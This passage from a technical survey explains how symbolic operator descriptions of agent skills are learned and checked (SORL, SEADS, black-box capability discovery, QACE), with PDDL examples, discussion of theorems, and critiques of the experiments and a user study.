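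where c is a constant. An operator that works 20% of the time has a bonus of 0.8c, which makes the planner likely to include it. At 95% the bonus has shrunk to 0.05c. The program practises operators in the order in which it found them, and moves on when all the earlier ones have passed a threshold.

### One operator, from the screen to the description

For the first room of *Montezuma's Revenge*, SORL's vocabulary consists of four positions (the middle, left and right ladders and the right door) and `keyexist`, which is true until the player picks up the key. Suppose that the global option happens to move the player from the middle ladder to the right ladder. The abstraction function converts the two screens into two sets of true predicates:

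- before: s₁ = {`atMiddleLadder`, `keyexist`}
- after: s₂ = {`atRightLadder`, `keyexist`}

The precondition is everything that was true before. The effect comes from subtracting the sets. The predicates in s₂ but not s₁ became true, and those in s₁ but not s₂ became false. Zhuo, Deng and colleagues (2021), in the preprint of *Creativity of AI*, which the group later extended, print the result. In PDDL it looks like this:

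```
(:action act0
  :precondition (and (atMiddleLadder) (keyexist))
  :effect (and (atRightLadder)
               (not (atMiddleLadder))
               (increase (quality) 0)))
```

`quality` is the total reward of the plan, and this walk yields no reward. The only evidence for the new operator is one random walk, so SORL creates an option that can start where the precondition is true and stops when the effect is true. Its network takes the screen as input and gets a reward of 100 for reaching the right ladder. Once the option's success ratio passes 95%, SORL moves on to the next operator.

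The precondition records where the player was when the change first happened, and is not based on a test of where the skill can run. The program then allows the option to start only there. The precondition also contains irrelevant facts. For example, the player can walk to the right door with or without the key, but SORL writes a separate operator for each case.

SORL saves training time by letting operators that change the same predicates share one option. The 11 operators for this room use seven options. Jin and colleagues describe the shared option's precondition as the union of the operators' preconditions. Taken literally, their formula would require the key to be both present and absent, so the option could never start. They presumably mean that either precondition is enough.

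### What the SORL experiments measured

The player scores 100 points for the key and 300 for opening a door. Six of the learned operators are enough to earn all 400:

| Operator | What the player does | Option | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| `act0` | Middle ladder to right ladder | `opt0` | 0 |
| `act4` | Right ladder to left ladder | `opt4` | 0 |
| `act5` | Pick up the key | `opt5` | 100 |
| `act7` | Left ladder to right ladder, with the key | `opt6` | 0 |
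| `act8` | Right ladder to middle ladder, with the key | `opt3` | 0 |
| `act10` | Middle ladder to right door, with the key | `opt1` | 300 |

The last three options had already learned the same walks without the key, so they needed only a little extra training. Jin and colleagues attribute SORL's faster learning to this reuse. SORL reached 400 points after about 700,000 samples, while SDRL and a hierarchical learner without a symbolic planner both needed more than 1.5 million.

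SORL was slower to reach the key, taking more than 300,000 steps. Random exploration mostly finds changes close to the starting point, and SORL practises these in order even if they lead away from the key. The extra practice helped here because the player had to come back the same way, but it would be wasted in a room where the detours led nowhere.

The other test was Office World, a small grid where the agent fetches coffee, mail or both and delivers them to an office. The grid is simple enough for the policies to be tables instead of neural networks. SORL earned rewards faster than the hierarchical learner in all three tasks. When Jin and colleagues gave it the options from the coffee and mail tasks, it learned to deliver coffee and mail together with about half the samples.

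SORL still had to learn a new option for the last delivery. It identifies an option by its exact effect, and delivering two things changes more predicates than delivering one, although the walk to the office is the same. The third task combines the first two in the same world, so this experiment doesn't test Jin and colleagues' conjecture that the skills would carry over to unseen environments.

### Adding larger tasks

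The extended version, SORL-HTN, adds hierarchical task networks, which break a large task into smaller ones. In Office World, for example, supplying the office with coffee could consist of getting coffee and then delivering it. People supply the list of tasks, and the program uses the sequences of operators the agent has run to learn how to break them down. When the agent explores, it tries operators it already has and takes random actions only if none applies.

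This could help readers, because a few named tasks are easier to follow than a long list of operators. However, the benefit of the extra level is still a conjecture. Zhuo and colleagues print no task breakdown that the program learned. Their introduction states that SORL-HTN clearly outperforms SORL in large environments, but the experiments section repeats SORL's results and has no separate numbers for SORL-HTN.

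### SEADS: skills with distinct, predictable effects

SORL first finds a change and then trains a skill to reproduce it, whereas SEADS (Symbolic Effect-Aware Diverse Skills) learns skills and their descriptions at the same time. In *Learning Temporally Extended Skills in Continuous Domains as Symbolic Actions for Planning*, Achterhold, Krimmel and Stueckler (2022) tested SEADS on board games that the agent plays by moving a cursor or a robot arm. In LightsOut, touching a field on a five-by-five board switches that field and its direct neighbours on or off, and the goal is to turn every field off. In TileSwap, the agent sorts nine numbered chips by swapping neighbours.

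The agent receives the state of the board as its symbolic state z. It also receives a number of skills, K, but no information about what they should do. Let z₀ be the board before a skill runs, z_T the board afterwards and k the number of the skill. Training maximizes the mutual information between the skill and the result:

I(z_T; k | z₀) = H(z_T | z₀) − H(z_T | z₀, k)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The first term is large if the skills together lead to many different boards. The second is small if the skill's number makes the result easy to predict. Maximizing the difference therefore favours skills that each do something different and do it reliably.

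To predict the results, SEADS trains a forward model q, a neural network that takes the board and a skill number and estimates the probability that each field will change. The basic reward for a skill is

R(k) = log [ q(z_T | z₀, k) / Σₖ′ q(z_T | z₀, k′) ] + log K

With 25 skills, a skill gets a reward of log 25, or about 3.2, for a result no other skill would produce. If all 25 would produce that result equally often, the reward is zero. If only two would, each still gets log 12.5, or about 2.5, which is too high to discourage duplicates. Achterhold and colleagues therefore subtract the score of the best competing skill, so exact duplicates get no reward. They add a bonus for changes that the model doesn't yet predict for any skill, and give the lowest possible reward if the board stays the same.

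They also relabel past attempts. If skill 3 produced a change that the model associates with skill 7, the program can store the attempt as an example of skill 7. This helps early in training, when the skills rarely match the predictions.

If skill 7 has learned to touch the centre of the LightsOut board, the model should give a probability of change close to 1 for the centre and its four neighbours, and close to 0 for the other 20 fields. If only those five lights are on, the model predicts a dark board, and the planner has found a one-step plan. For longer plans, the planner applies the model to its own predictions until it reaches the goal.

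SEADS found nearly all the possible moves without anyone telling it that touching single fields was useful. The test boards needed up to five moves, and the agent could make a new plan after each skill:

| Game | Control | Moves learned, on average | Boards solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| LightsOut | Cursor | 24.9 of 25 | 100% |
| TileSwap | Cursor | 12 of 12 | 100% |
| LightsOut | Simulated two-joint arm | 24.3 of 25 | 95.8% |
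| TileSwap | Simulated two-joint arm | 11.8 of 12 | 95.5% |
| LightsOut | Simulated Jaco robot arm | 23.6 of 25 | 94.9% |
| TileSwap | Simulated Jaco robot arm | 11.5 of 12 | 98.8% |

Neither of the two comparison methods made any progress with the Jaco arm. Achterhold and colleagues also trained a real robot arm to play LightsOut on a tablet, and after about 43.5 hours it solved all 25 test boards. Because replanning lets the agent recover from wrong predictions, these success rates don't show how often individual predictions were right.

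Larger boards were harder for SEADS, which had found about 119 of 169 moves on a 13-by-13 board after 1.5 million steps. The method also suits only environments where it makes sense to learn a separate skill for every symbolic change, as in a board game.

SEADS learns effects but no preconditions, because it assumes that every skill can start in every state. It stores its descriptions in a network rather than in a file of operators. For LightsOut, a person could still write them out by querying the model for the fields each skill changes. This is harder for TileSwap, whose vocabulary has 81 predicates, one for each combination of chip and field. One swap changes four of them, and the same skill can change any of 36 such sets, depending on which chips are swapped. A PDDL operator with parameters for the chips could cover all 36 in a few lines, but SEADS doesn't produce one.

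### Does anyone find the operators easier to understand?

Jin and colleagues claim that SORL's operators make its policies interpretable and describe the reasons for its decisions in terms that people can understand. As evidence, they show learned operators with English explanations. They didn't ask anyone to predict the agent's behaviour from the operators, or measure how long the descriptions were. The claim is plausible, since `atRightLadder` is clearly easier to understand than `symbol20`, but several features of the operators could mislead readers.

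The operator for picking up the key only makes `keyexist` false, so readers have to infer that the player now has it. No predicate represents an open door, and `act10` reflects the door only through a reward of 300 for arriving there after the key has gone. The phrases "with key" and "without key" come from the researchers' explanations, not from the program.

Even the position predicates don't quite mean what their names suggest. The global option stops at the first symbolic change, yet one recorded change goes directly from the middle ladder to the right ladder. So `atMiddleLadder` apparently stays true while the player is walking, and means "last at the middle ladder". This would also explain why picking up the key doesn't change the player's listed position. SDRL, by contrast, treated the key as a separate location, and walking back from it to the left ladder was its own subtask.

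The tables in the extended version also contain labelling errors. The walk from the middle ladder to the right ladder is `act0` in one table but `act1` in another, although `act1` should mean the walk to the right door. In Office World, `opt1` means delivering coffee in the first task and getting mail in the third. These are editing mistakes rather than faults in the method, but a test with readers would probably have exposed them.

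The operators also don't give the reason for choosing a skill, which lies in the plan and its rewards.

SORL's better evidence for its descriptions is the success ratio, which measures something close to soundness but doesn't measure coverage. A ratio of 95% means that the listed effect came true in 95 of 100 attempts. But those attempts started only in states that the agent's plans had led to, which may be a small part of the states that satisfy the precondition. The test also checks only the listed effects, so an attempt can count as a success even if it changes another predicate.

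### When the vocabulary lacks a predicate

Without `unguarded` in the vocabulary of the grid game with the monster, SORL could still learn an operator for fetching the key, but its precondition could only be that the key is on the floor. The soundness of this shorter precondition was 76%, so if all starting states are equally likely, the success ratio will settle at about 76% however long the network trains.

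A developer would see the same symbolic state sometimes lead to success and sometimes to failure. A half-trained network or a skill that fails at random produces the same pattern, but more practice would help only the half-trained network. SORL would keep practising whatever the cause, and because it works through operators in order, later ones would have to wait. It also writes no operator for failed attempts, whereas the learned description of the Treasure Game included a missed jump as a second outcome with its own probability.

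A missing predicate doesn't always reduce the success ratio, because the policy receives the raw state and not just the symbols. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, a rotating skull moves between the two lower ladders. SORL has no predicate for it, but its network receives the screen image and can learn to avoid the skull. The agent still reached 400 points, although someone reading the operators wouldn't learn that the skull exists. The ratio falls when the policy can't compensate, either because success is impossible from some states or because the policy hasn't been trained enough.

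The drop in the success ratio of SDRL's skull subtask, from 90% to zero, shows how hard it is to identify the cause. Lyu and colleagues attributed it to the instability of deep Q-learning, their training method. They may well be right, but the ratio would have looked the same if the network had depended on some fact about the skull that the vocabulary left out.

An incomplete description of one skill can also make a different skill fail. Guan, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2022), in *Leveraging Approximate Symbolic Models for Reinforcement Learning via Skill Diversity*, gave agents deliberately incomplete descriptions of a household task. One comparison method failed because it learned to pick up only the nearest key. If a door needs a different key, "pick up a key" can have a perfect success ratio while "open the door" keeps failing, so a developer who inspects only the failing skill will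 miss the cause.

*VisualPredicator* (2024), a system that learns predicates for robot planning, distinguishes plans that break down because a skill fails from plans where every skill runs but the goal remains unmet. In the second case, the success ratios may all be high, so only checking the final goal shows that the descriptions are missing something.

One remedy is to learn several ways of achieving the same symbolic effect. States with identical symbols can differ in how useful they are for the rest of a task, so the skills in *Learning Neuro-Symbolic Skills for Bilevel Planning* (Silver, Athalye and colleagues, 2022) can aim for different raw states that match the same effect. If none works, the planner tries another sequence of skills. Guan and colleagues likewise trained a varied set of skills for each symbolic step, and their agent solved every task with a high success rate despite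 the incomplete descriptions. But neither method adds the missing predicate, so even if an agent learned to fetch the right key for each door, its operator would still specify only "a key".

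## Describing a finished agent by questioning it: capability discovery

SORL and SEADS produce readable descriptions because their designers planned for them before training. Many agents are already finished when users get them, and their developers may not disclose how they work. Verma, Marpally and Srivastava (2021), in *Discovering User-Interpretable Capabilities of Black-Box Planning Agents*, treat such an agent as a black box. Their program takes the agent, a simulator for it to act in, and predicates the user understands. It sets the agent small tasks in the simulator, records which the agent completes, and returns a list of changes the agent can bring about.

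Their running example is a game modelled on *The Legend of Zelda*. The hero, Link, has to defeat a spider called Ganon, get a key and escape through a door. Ganon cannot move. The agent sees pixels and presses one of five keys: four for directions, and E for actions such as picking up the key or defeating Ganon. The user's vocabulary has seven predicates. One of them, `next_to`, is true of Ganon, the key or the door when Link stands in an adjacent cell. The program learned this description, shown here with shorter parameter names:

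```
(:capability c4
  :parameters (?p ?c1 ?m ?c2)
  :precondition (and (next_to ?m) (alive ?m)
                     (at ?m ?c2) (at ?p ?c1))
  :effect (and (not (alive ?m)) (not (at ?m ?c2))
               (not (next_to ?m)) (clear ?c2)))
```

In English, this means that if Link is next to a living Ganon, the agent can reach a state where Ganon is defeated and Ganon's cell is empty.

Verma and colleagues call `c4` a capability rather than an action. The actions are the five keystrokes, which even an untrained agent has. Capabilities depend on what the agent can achieve with those keystrokes through its planning or policy, so a software update can add or remove capabilities without changing the keys.

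### From recordings to candidate capabilities

The program first gives the agent random tasks, each consisting of a start state and a goal state, and records every state the agent passes through. It then translates the recordings into the user's vocabulary.

Suppose that Link is in cell 6 and faces up, and Ganon is in cell 5, directly to the right. The agent presses the key for "right", which only turns Link, and then presses E. The recording contains three raw states, which translate as follows:

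- **Link faces up:** `(alive ganon)`, `(at link cell6)`, `(at ganon cell5)`, `(next_to ganon)`
- **Link faces right:** the same four statements
- **After pressing E:** `(at link cell6)`, `(clear cell5)`

The first two states look identical because no predicate records which way Link faces. The program drops the repeat and stores the one remaining change as a candidate capability. It finds the effects by subtraction, as SORL does.

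The program treats the precondition more cautiously than SORL, which includes everything that was true beforehand. From this recording, it infers only that the capability cannot require `(alive ganon)` to be false, because Ganon was alive when the capability worked, and cannot require `has_key` to be true, because Link had no key. The recording doesn't show whether Ganon has to be alive or whether Link has to be without the key.

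Next, the program replaces objects with numbered parameters in order of appearance. Ganon becomes `?1`, Link `?2`, cell 6 `?3` and cell 5 `?4`, so `(at link cell6)` becomes `(at ?2 ?3)`. If another recording shows the same pattern in different cells, the program merges the two candidates.

Taken literally, this procedure would also make every step to a new cell a candidate, since each step changes `at`. But Verma and colleagues showed users six capabilities, none of which is a single step: go next to Ganon, go next to the key, go next to the door, defeat Ganon, pick up the key, and open the door. The list is presumably so short because the implementation lets users specify which properties interest them.

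The candidates are still incomplete. The subtraction misses an effect if the statement the capability makes true was true already. A few recordings also can't show which of the facts that were true beforehand mattered, so the program has to try the capability under other conditions to find out.

### Finding a question on which two descriptions disagree

The method for choosing these trials comes from an earlier algorithm by the same three researchers. In *Asking the Right Questions*, Verma, Marpally and Srivastava (2019) imagine someone who wants a robot to deliver groceries but doesn't know whether it can. They assume that the robot's list of actions is known and that only their preconditions and effects are unknown.

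Even a tiny problem has too many possible descriptions to check one by one. In an action's precondition, a statement can be positive (it must be true), negative (it must be false) or absent. The effect has the same three modes, which gives nine combinations for each statement in each action. Two are redundant, because an action doesn't need to make a statement true if it already requires it to be true, or false if it already requires it to be false. With the remaining seven, a problem with five statements and two actions has 7¹⁰ possible descriptions, or about 280 million.

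The algorithm avoids this by settling one place at a time, such as "`alive` in the precondition of `c4`". It creates three versions of the description, one for each mode, and looks for a query for which two of them predict different responses. A query is a starting state and a plan. The response is the number of steps the agent managed to execute and the state it ended up in. Once a response rules out a mode, the algorithm skips every more detailed description that contains it.

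An ordinary planner finds the query. The algorithm builds an artificial planning problem with two copies of every statement, one for each version of the description. An action is available if at least one version permits it:

- If both versions permit it, each copy changes according to its own version.
- If only one version permits it, a special flag becomes true.

The goal is a state in which the flag is true or the two copies differ. The two versions make different predictions about any plan that reaches this goal. Verma and colleagues proved that the artificial problem has a solution exactly when there is a query on which the two versions' predictions differ. The planner needs a starting state, and in their experiments it could choose from up to 60 that the agent had reached by acting at random.

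Successful plans are more informative than failed ones. Suppose the algorithm is comparing two incomplete descriptions of loading a package into a truck. Both require only that the truck be at the loading place, but one includes the effect that the package ends up in the truck, and the other includes no effect. The algorithm asks the agent to load a package that is somewhere else, and the agent can't. This rules out neither description, because both lack the precondition that the package be at the loading place. The algorithm then looks for a similar state in which loading works, and varies the additional facts in that state to find out which ones matter.

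Sometimes two versions make the same predictions in every situation, so no query can separate them and the algorithm keeps both. Verma and colleagues proved that the algorithm always finishes, and that every description it returns is equivalent to the agent's true model if the true model can be written in this form.

They tested it on ten standard planning problems, where the "agent" was a hidden PDDL file. Gripper, with 30 places to settle, took 17 queries, and Freecell, with 2,000, took 535. They also tested it on two simulated games whose states it received as images, using classifiers they had written for each predicate. The algorithm found the correct model for both games. One of them, Doors, has only 40 places by the same count but took 252 queries on average. This contradicts the paper's remark that the algorithm never needs as many queries as there are places.

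A comparison with FAMA, a program that learns only from recordings, shows why queries are useful. FAMA sometimes came close to the correct model sooner, but its accuracy then kept rising and falling as new recordings arrived, so a user would not have known when to stop adding them. FAMA also added false conditions to its model when the recordings didn't show everything an action could do.

### Posing the question to an agent that sees pixels

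Capability discovery can't use these queries directly. A plan might consist of "go next to Ganon" followed by `c4`, but the agent can't interpret the words or the capabilities. The program also can't substitute a fixed list of keystrokes, because the right keystrokes depend on where Link is standing.

The program therefore turns the plan into a series of waypoints. It uses the current description to predict the symbolic state after each capability, and converts each one into a complete raw state of the game. The agent receives these raw states in pairs and tries to get from the first to the second using its normal method. Each pair is a reachability query, and the only possible responses are success and failure. The program stops at the first waypoint that the agent does not reach.

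Verma and colleagues illustrate this with `(alive ?m)` in the precondition of `c4`. There are three versions:

| Version | What `c4` requires | Prediction if Link is next to a living Ganon |
|---|---|---|
| M₊ | Ganon is alive | `c4` works |
| M₋ | Ganon is not alive | `c4` cannot start |
| M∅ | Either | `c4` works |

The program compares M₊ with M₋. The first waypoint is a state in which Link is next to a living Ganon, and the second is the same state without Ganon. The agent gets from one to the other, which M₋ declares impossible, so the program eliminates M₋. (The recording had in fact already ruled out M₋, because Ganon was alive when the capability worked. The full algorithm would skip this query.)

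The published example ends with both M₊ and M∅ remaining. Separating them would require a state where Ganon is defeated but still next to Link. The effects of `c4` suggest that a defeated Ganon disappears from its cell, so the game probably has no such state. In that case both versions are correct, and including `alive` is a matter of style. It makes the description easier to read, but a reader could wrongly infer that Link sometimes stands next to a defeated Ganon.

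The query does help with other predicates. If Link had the key in every recorded fight, SORL would include `has_key` in the precondition. Here the program can instead place Link next to Ganon without the key and see whether the agent still wins.

### What the theorems guarantee

Verma and colleagues prove two main properties of the finished list. The first is maximal consistency. A list is consistent with the recordings if every symbolic change in them is an instance of some capability on the list. It is maximally consistent if, in addition, any further condition or effect would go beyond the evidence, meaning that it would contradict at least one possible recording from an agent that could also have produced all the existing ones. For example, adding `has_key` to the precondition of `c4` would contradict a possible recording in which an agent defeats Ganon without the key. This property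 keeps out irrelevant conditions like those in SORL's operators.

The second property is realizability. Let f be the abstraction function. A capability c is realizable if

for every raw state s where f(s) satisfies the precondition of c, there are actions a₁, …, aₙ that lead from s to a state matching the effect of c

This resembles a soundness of 100%, since it has to hold in every raw state the precondition covers. But it only requires that a suitable sequence of keystrokes exists. A search program that tries all sequences will eventually find it, but a fixed policy may never choose it, even though the capability counts as realizable. For an agent with a fixed policy, the theorem therefore guarantees less than the words "the agent can" suggest.

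Another theorem shows that if every capability has some chance of appearing in a random recording, the probability of finding them all approaches 1 as the number of recordings grows. It doesn't establish how many recordings are enough, so a capability's absence from a real list is weak evidence that the agent lacks it.

All of this depends on four assumptions:

- **Determinism.** The same action in the same state always has the same result. The grid game with the randomly moving monster would violate this, whereas Ganon stays in place.
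- **Full observability.** The agent sees the complete state. Verma, in *Sample Efficient Paradigms for Personalized Assessment of Taskable AI Systems*, still listed partial observability as future work in 2023.
- **An expressive vocabulary.** It must be possible to write correct, deterministic descriptions of the capabilities using the user's predicates.
- **Local connectivity.** If two raw states look the same in the vocabulary, the agent's actions can take it from either one to the other.

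Two later papers from the same group, *Learning AI-System Capabilities under Stochasticity* (Verma, Karia and colleagues, 2023) and *Discovering and Learning Probabilistic Models of Black-Box AI Capabilities* (Bramblett, Karia and colleagues, 2025), allow for random outcomes.

The assumption about vocabulary is stronger than it looks. Verma and colleagues emphasize that the user's concepts may be imprecise. In a world of stacked blocks, for example, they define "a is on b" as "a is higher than b and at the same horizontal position", which is also true when a third block lies between them. The method allows predicates to blur such details only if the details never affect what the agent can do next. If picking up b depends on how many blocks are on top of it, the assumption fails and the proofs no longer hold. Neither the user nor the program can check the assumption in advance, because they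 would first have to know the agent's capabilities.

### How a one-way door breaks local connectivity

Suppose a room of ten squares has a turnstile across the middle, with four squares to the west and six to the east. The agent can pass through only from west to east. A key lies on the west side. The vocabulary can express that the agent is in the room, that the key is on the floor and that the agent holds the key, but it has no predicate for the two sides.

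In the recordings, the agent starts on the west side and picks up the key. The program's candidate description is that the agent can get the key if the agent is in the room and the key is on the floor. To check this, the program has to convert "the agent is in the room" into a raw state by choosing a square for the agent. If it chooses one on the west side, the agent succeeds and the program keeps the description. But the description also covers the six eastern squares, from which the agent can't reach the key. If the agent is equally likely to start on any square, the description's soundness is only 40%.

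The proof of realizability fails at the step from one raw state to all the others. That step assumes that an agent starting in the wrong part of the room can first walk to the part where the capability is known to work, but the turnstile prevents this.

Adding a predicate for "west of the turnstile" would fix the description. The two sides would then be different symbolic states, and the agent can move freely within each. Passing through the turnstile would become a separate capability, with no capability for going back. So irreversible changes are harmless if the vocabulary records them. In Escape, one of the test games, the player pushes blocks into holes and presumably can't get them out again, but the vocabulary has predicates for both blocks and holes. A battery that runs down is more dangerous, because a user could easily forget to include a predicate for it. The symbolic state would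 then be the same whether the battery was full or empty.

The direction Link faces is also missing from the vocabulary, but this causes no trouble because the agent can turn Link from any direction to any other without changing the symbolic state. For example, if Link faces up and the agent presses "right", Link turns without leaving the cell.

### Tests on four games

Verma and colleagues tested their program on the Zelda game and three others from a framework for general video-game playing. In Cook-Me-Pasta, the player combines ingredients in the right order, some of which may be behind a locked door. In Escape, the player pushes blocks into holes to clear a path to some cheese. In Snowman, the player carries the three parts of a snowman to a goal cell and stacks them in order. For each game and grid size, a program generated a random level, and the agent's solution served as the recording.

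The experiment used two kinds of agent. Search agents used A*, a standard search algorithm, to look for a path to each waypoint. Policy agents followed a fixed rule for choosing actions. Verma and colleagues write that such a policy could be learned, but they programmed the ones in this experiment by hand. The method does not need to look inside the agent, so it should in principle also work with a neural network. But the experiment did not include any agent trained by reinforcement learning, and a trained network may fail in less regular ways than a handwritten rule.

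Larger grids required more queries in all four games. Policy agents needed more queries than search agents in almost every case, because the waypoints often weren't on the policy's route. But each of their queries took less time, because a policy agent only has to follow its policy, while a search agent has to explore the possible routes.

A failed exhaustive search shows that no route to the waypoint exists, but a policy agent can fail either because the precondition is false or because the policy went somewhere else. The program can't tell which from a single response.

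Verma and colleagues report only the number of queries and the time per query. They rely on their theorems for the correctness of the descriptions and report no measurements of soundness or coverage. Such measurements would have been especially useful for the policy agents, for which realizability guarantees the least.

### The user study

Verma and colleagues' system came with a test on readers, unlike the systems in the earlier sections. They recruited 108 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and randomly divided them into two groups of 54. Everyone read the rules of the Zelda game. One group also read descriptions of the five keystrokes, and the other read English versions of the six capabilities. The English version of `c4` listed four conditions, such as "The monster is not defeated", and four results.

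After each description, participants chose a short phrase that summarized it. The capability group had eight phrases to choose from, two of which fitted none of the capabilities. Participants then answered five questions. For each, they saw pictures of the game at the start and at the end, and chose which of five sequences would lead from one to the other. The sequences consisted of capabilities for one group and keystrokes for the other.

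A sixth question contained its own answer, and the researchers discarded the responses of anyone who got it wrong. They report discarding 23 responses and analysing 41 from the keystroke group and 43 from the capability group. That makes 84 analysed responses, but 108 less 23 is 85. One missing response would hardly change the result.

The capability group answered faster on all five questions, and the differences were statistically significant (p < 0.05). It also gave more correct answers, but the reported significance test covers only the times.

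The summaries show that most people understood the descriptions:

| Capability | Chose the correct phrase | Most common mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Go next to Ganon | 100% | none |
| Go next to the key | 100% | none |
| Go next to the door | 91% | "Go next to Wall" |
| Defeat Ganon | 100% | none |
| Pick up the key | 84% | "Break Key" |
| Open the door | 100% | none |

About seven of the 43 participants thought the agent broke the key when picking it up, a serious misunderstanding for anyone who wants to know whether the agent can then open the door. Participants chose from eight phrases, which is easier than explaining a description in their own words, so the table probably overstates how well people would understand the descriptions without help.

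The study supports the fairly narrow conclusion that people can work out how to get from one state to another more quickly with capabilities than with keystrokes. This is not surprising, because the keystroke answers in the printed example are strings of about a dozen letters, which participants had to trace across the board one at a time, while a sequence of capabilities is much shorter. Later survey questions also referred to each capability by the phrase the participant had chosen as its name, so someone who had picked "Defeat Ganon" could answer from that name and the rules of the game, without remembering any preconditions or effects. A third group that saw only the names would have shown how much the full descriptions contribute.

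Nor did the study test whether readers notice a wrong description. Suppose that the program had left `next_to` out of the precondition of `c4`, so that Link could apparently defeat Ganon from across the room. Participants might have spotted the error, or they might have trusted the text and answered just as quickly. This matters because a clear but false description could be worse than a confusing one. (Measures of readability based on the size of a description can't detect this either.)

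### What an agent can do and what it would do

Survey participants answered questions about which sequence Link *can* take, not about what a particular agent would do when left alone. They could not have predicted the agent's behavior from the capabilities. In the Zelda game, for example, Link has to defeat Ganon and get the key, in either order. The list includes both capabilities but doesn't show which one the agent tends to use first.

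Verma and colleagues aim to show what kinds of problem an agent could solve, and contrast their work with methods that explain how it would solve a problem. A reachability query fits this aim because it tests whether the agent can reach a given state, not whether it would ever go there without being asked.

In the grid game with the key, door and monster, an agent that accepts any goal could walk onto the monster's square on request if the monster stood still. A complete list of capabilities would include this, even though the same agent would never do it while trying to open the door. A reader who took the list as a forecast of the agent's behavior would wrongly expect it to walk onto the monster's square and lose the game.

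An agent trained with a single reward usually has no input for a requested goal, so a tester can only place it in the first state, let it run and check whether it passes through the second. The hand-coded policy agents seem to have worked in much the same way, since Verma and colleagues write that these agents responded by following their policy. A success shows something about what the policy would do, but only from that starting state, which may never occur in ordinary play. A failure shows only that the policy did something else, even though the keystrokes available to the agent might easily have reached the second state.

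So the same printed capability can mean two things. It means that a search agent can produce the effect on request, but that a fixed policy produced the effect from certain starting states, some of them artificial. The PDDL doesn't show which meaning applies, so a reader also has to know what kind of agent the program tested.

Which meaning is more useful depends on the reader's purpose. Someone deciding which jobs to give a delivery robot needs to know what it can do. So does someone who wants to be sure it cannot open a particular door, although a short list of capabilities is poor evidence for that. But one of the questions in the grocery example was whether the robot thought it would be all right to carry refrigerated food in an ordinary bag. A simulator can show that the robot can carry the food that way. To learn whether it would choose to, someone has to give it a normal delivery,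 leave both kinds of bag within reach and see which one it takes.

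## When outcomes are uncertain or the agent changes: probabilistic capability models

A skill that succeeds nine times in ten can have more than one effect. Verma and colleagues' capability discovery method excludes such skills because it assumes that the same action in the same state always has the same result. It also describes the agent only as it was during the tests, although further training may change what the agent can do. The same research group has worked on both problems. QACE and PCML learn several outcomes for each capability, with their probabilities, and DAAISy updates an old description after the agent has changed.

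### One precondition, several outcomes

A probabilistic operator has one precondition and a list of outcomes, exactly one of which occurs each time the skill runs. With invented numbers, "fetch the key" could look like this in PPDDL:

```
(:action fetch-key
  :parameters (?k - key)
  :precondition (and (on-floor ?k) (unguarded ?k))
  :effect (probabilistic
    0.8 (and (holding ?k) (not (on-floor ?k)))
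    0.1 (and (holding ?k) (not (on-floor ?k))
             (not (unguarded ?k)))
    0.1 (not (unguarded ?k))))
```

In the first two outcomes, which together have a probability of 90%, the agent gets the key. They differ in whether the monster has come close by then. In the third, the monster cuts the agent off and the key stays on the floor.

The deterministic operator for this skill left out the failures and wrongly implied that the monster would still be at a distance afterwards. The new version corrects both faults, and a planner can use it to compare this skill with a slower but safer one.

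However, the probabilities depend on where the agent and the monster start. The agent's chances are better if the monster begins in the opposite corner than if it begins three steps from the key. The precondition covers both cases, so the 90% is an average over whichever starting states someone tested. A missing predicate can also make the outcome look random. Without `unguarded`, the operator's 76% soundness in the simplified game would appear as a 76% chance of success.

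### QACE: learning the outcomes of named capabilities

Verma, Karia and Srivastava, in *Autonomous Capability Assessment of Sequential Decision-Making Systems in Stochastic Settings* (2023), use a café robot as their example. The robot offers capabilities called `pick-item`, `place-item` and `move`, but the names don't tell its owner when each one works or what it does. Their description of `pick-item` requires that the arm is empty, the robot has charge, and the robot and the item are at the same place. It has three outcomes:

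- 70%: the robot holds the item.
- 20%: the robot runs out of charge.
- 10%: nothing changes.

QACE (Query-based Autonomous Capability Estimation) learns probabilistic descriptions of an agent's capabilities from their names, a vocabulary of predicates and a simulator. Since a probability can be any number between 0 and 1, there are infinitely many possible descriptions. QACE therefore first learns only which outcomes are possible, then estimates their probabilities.

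In the first stage, QACE settles one predicate in one place at a time, like the group's earlier query algorithm. For example, it finds a state in which the robot has charge and can move, then runs `move` from an otherwise identical state without charge. The robot fails, so charge belongs in the precondition.

This works because the robot fails visibly when it cannot start a capability. It also depends on finding a state where the capability works, since otherwise a failure could have some other cause. In the worst case, that search takes exponential time. QACE shortens it by exploring with the capabilities it has already learned, running them in the simulator only where they should succeed.

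The earlier algorithm could ask the agent to follow a fixed plan, but when the first step can end in several ways, the rest of the plan may not fit the result. A QACE query therefore contains a policy over capabilities. For example, the policy might have the robot pick up an item if its arm is empty and the item is on the table, and go to the dishwasher if it is holding the item but is not there yet. A planner for uncertain outcomes constructs a policy that leads to a situation where two versions of the description make different predictions. The robot then follows this policy several times (five in the experiments).

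In the second stage, QACE estimates the probability of each outcome by counting how often it occurred. If `pick-item` ran 50 times and the robot ended up holding the item 35 times, that outcome gets a probability of 70%. With 50 runs, this estimate has a standard error of about six percentage points, so its second digit is unreliable.

### When QACE converges, and how well it did

QACE's two theorems use "sound" and "complete" in a logical sense. A description is sound if every transition it allows is possible for the agent, and complete if it allows every transition that is possible. Neither property involves a success rate, so a description that assigns two outcomes a probability of 50% each can be sound and complete even if one of them occurs 99% of the time.

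The first theorem states that the description is sound and complete before QACE adds the probabilities, provided that the vocabulary can express the agent's true behaviour. The theorem also claims soundness when the vocabulary lacks some of the necessary predicates, but the proof shows only that every condition in the description is correct. If a condition is missing, the description would allow impossible transitions.

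According to the second theorem, the estimated probabilities approach the true ones as the number of repetitions grows to infinity. This requires the outcomes to be identifiable, meaning that for at least one starting state, an observer can tell them apart. For example, if a skill either closes a door or does nothing, both outcomes look the same when the door is already closed, so only runs that start with an open door can be counted.

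Verma and colleagues tested QACE on the café robot and on four simulated agents. They measured accuracy with the variational distance, the average difference between the true and the learned probability of a transition:

δ = (1/|D|) Σ | P_true(s′ | s, c) − P_learned(s′ | s, c) |

Here D is a set of test transitions, each leading from state s through capability c to state s′. The distance was close to zero for all five agents. QACE learned each description from a single problem with at most seven objects. The test problems contained more objects, so the parameterized operators generalized to larger worlds.

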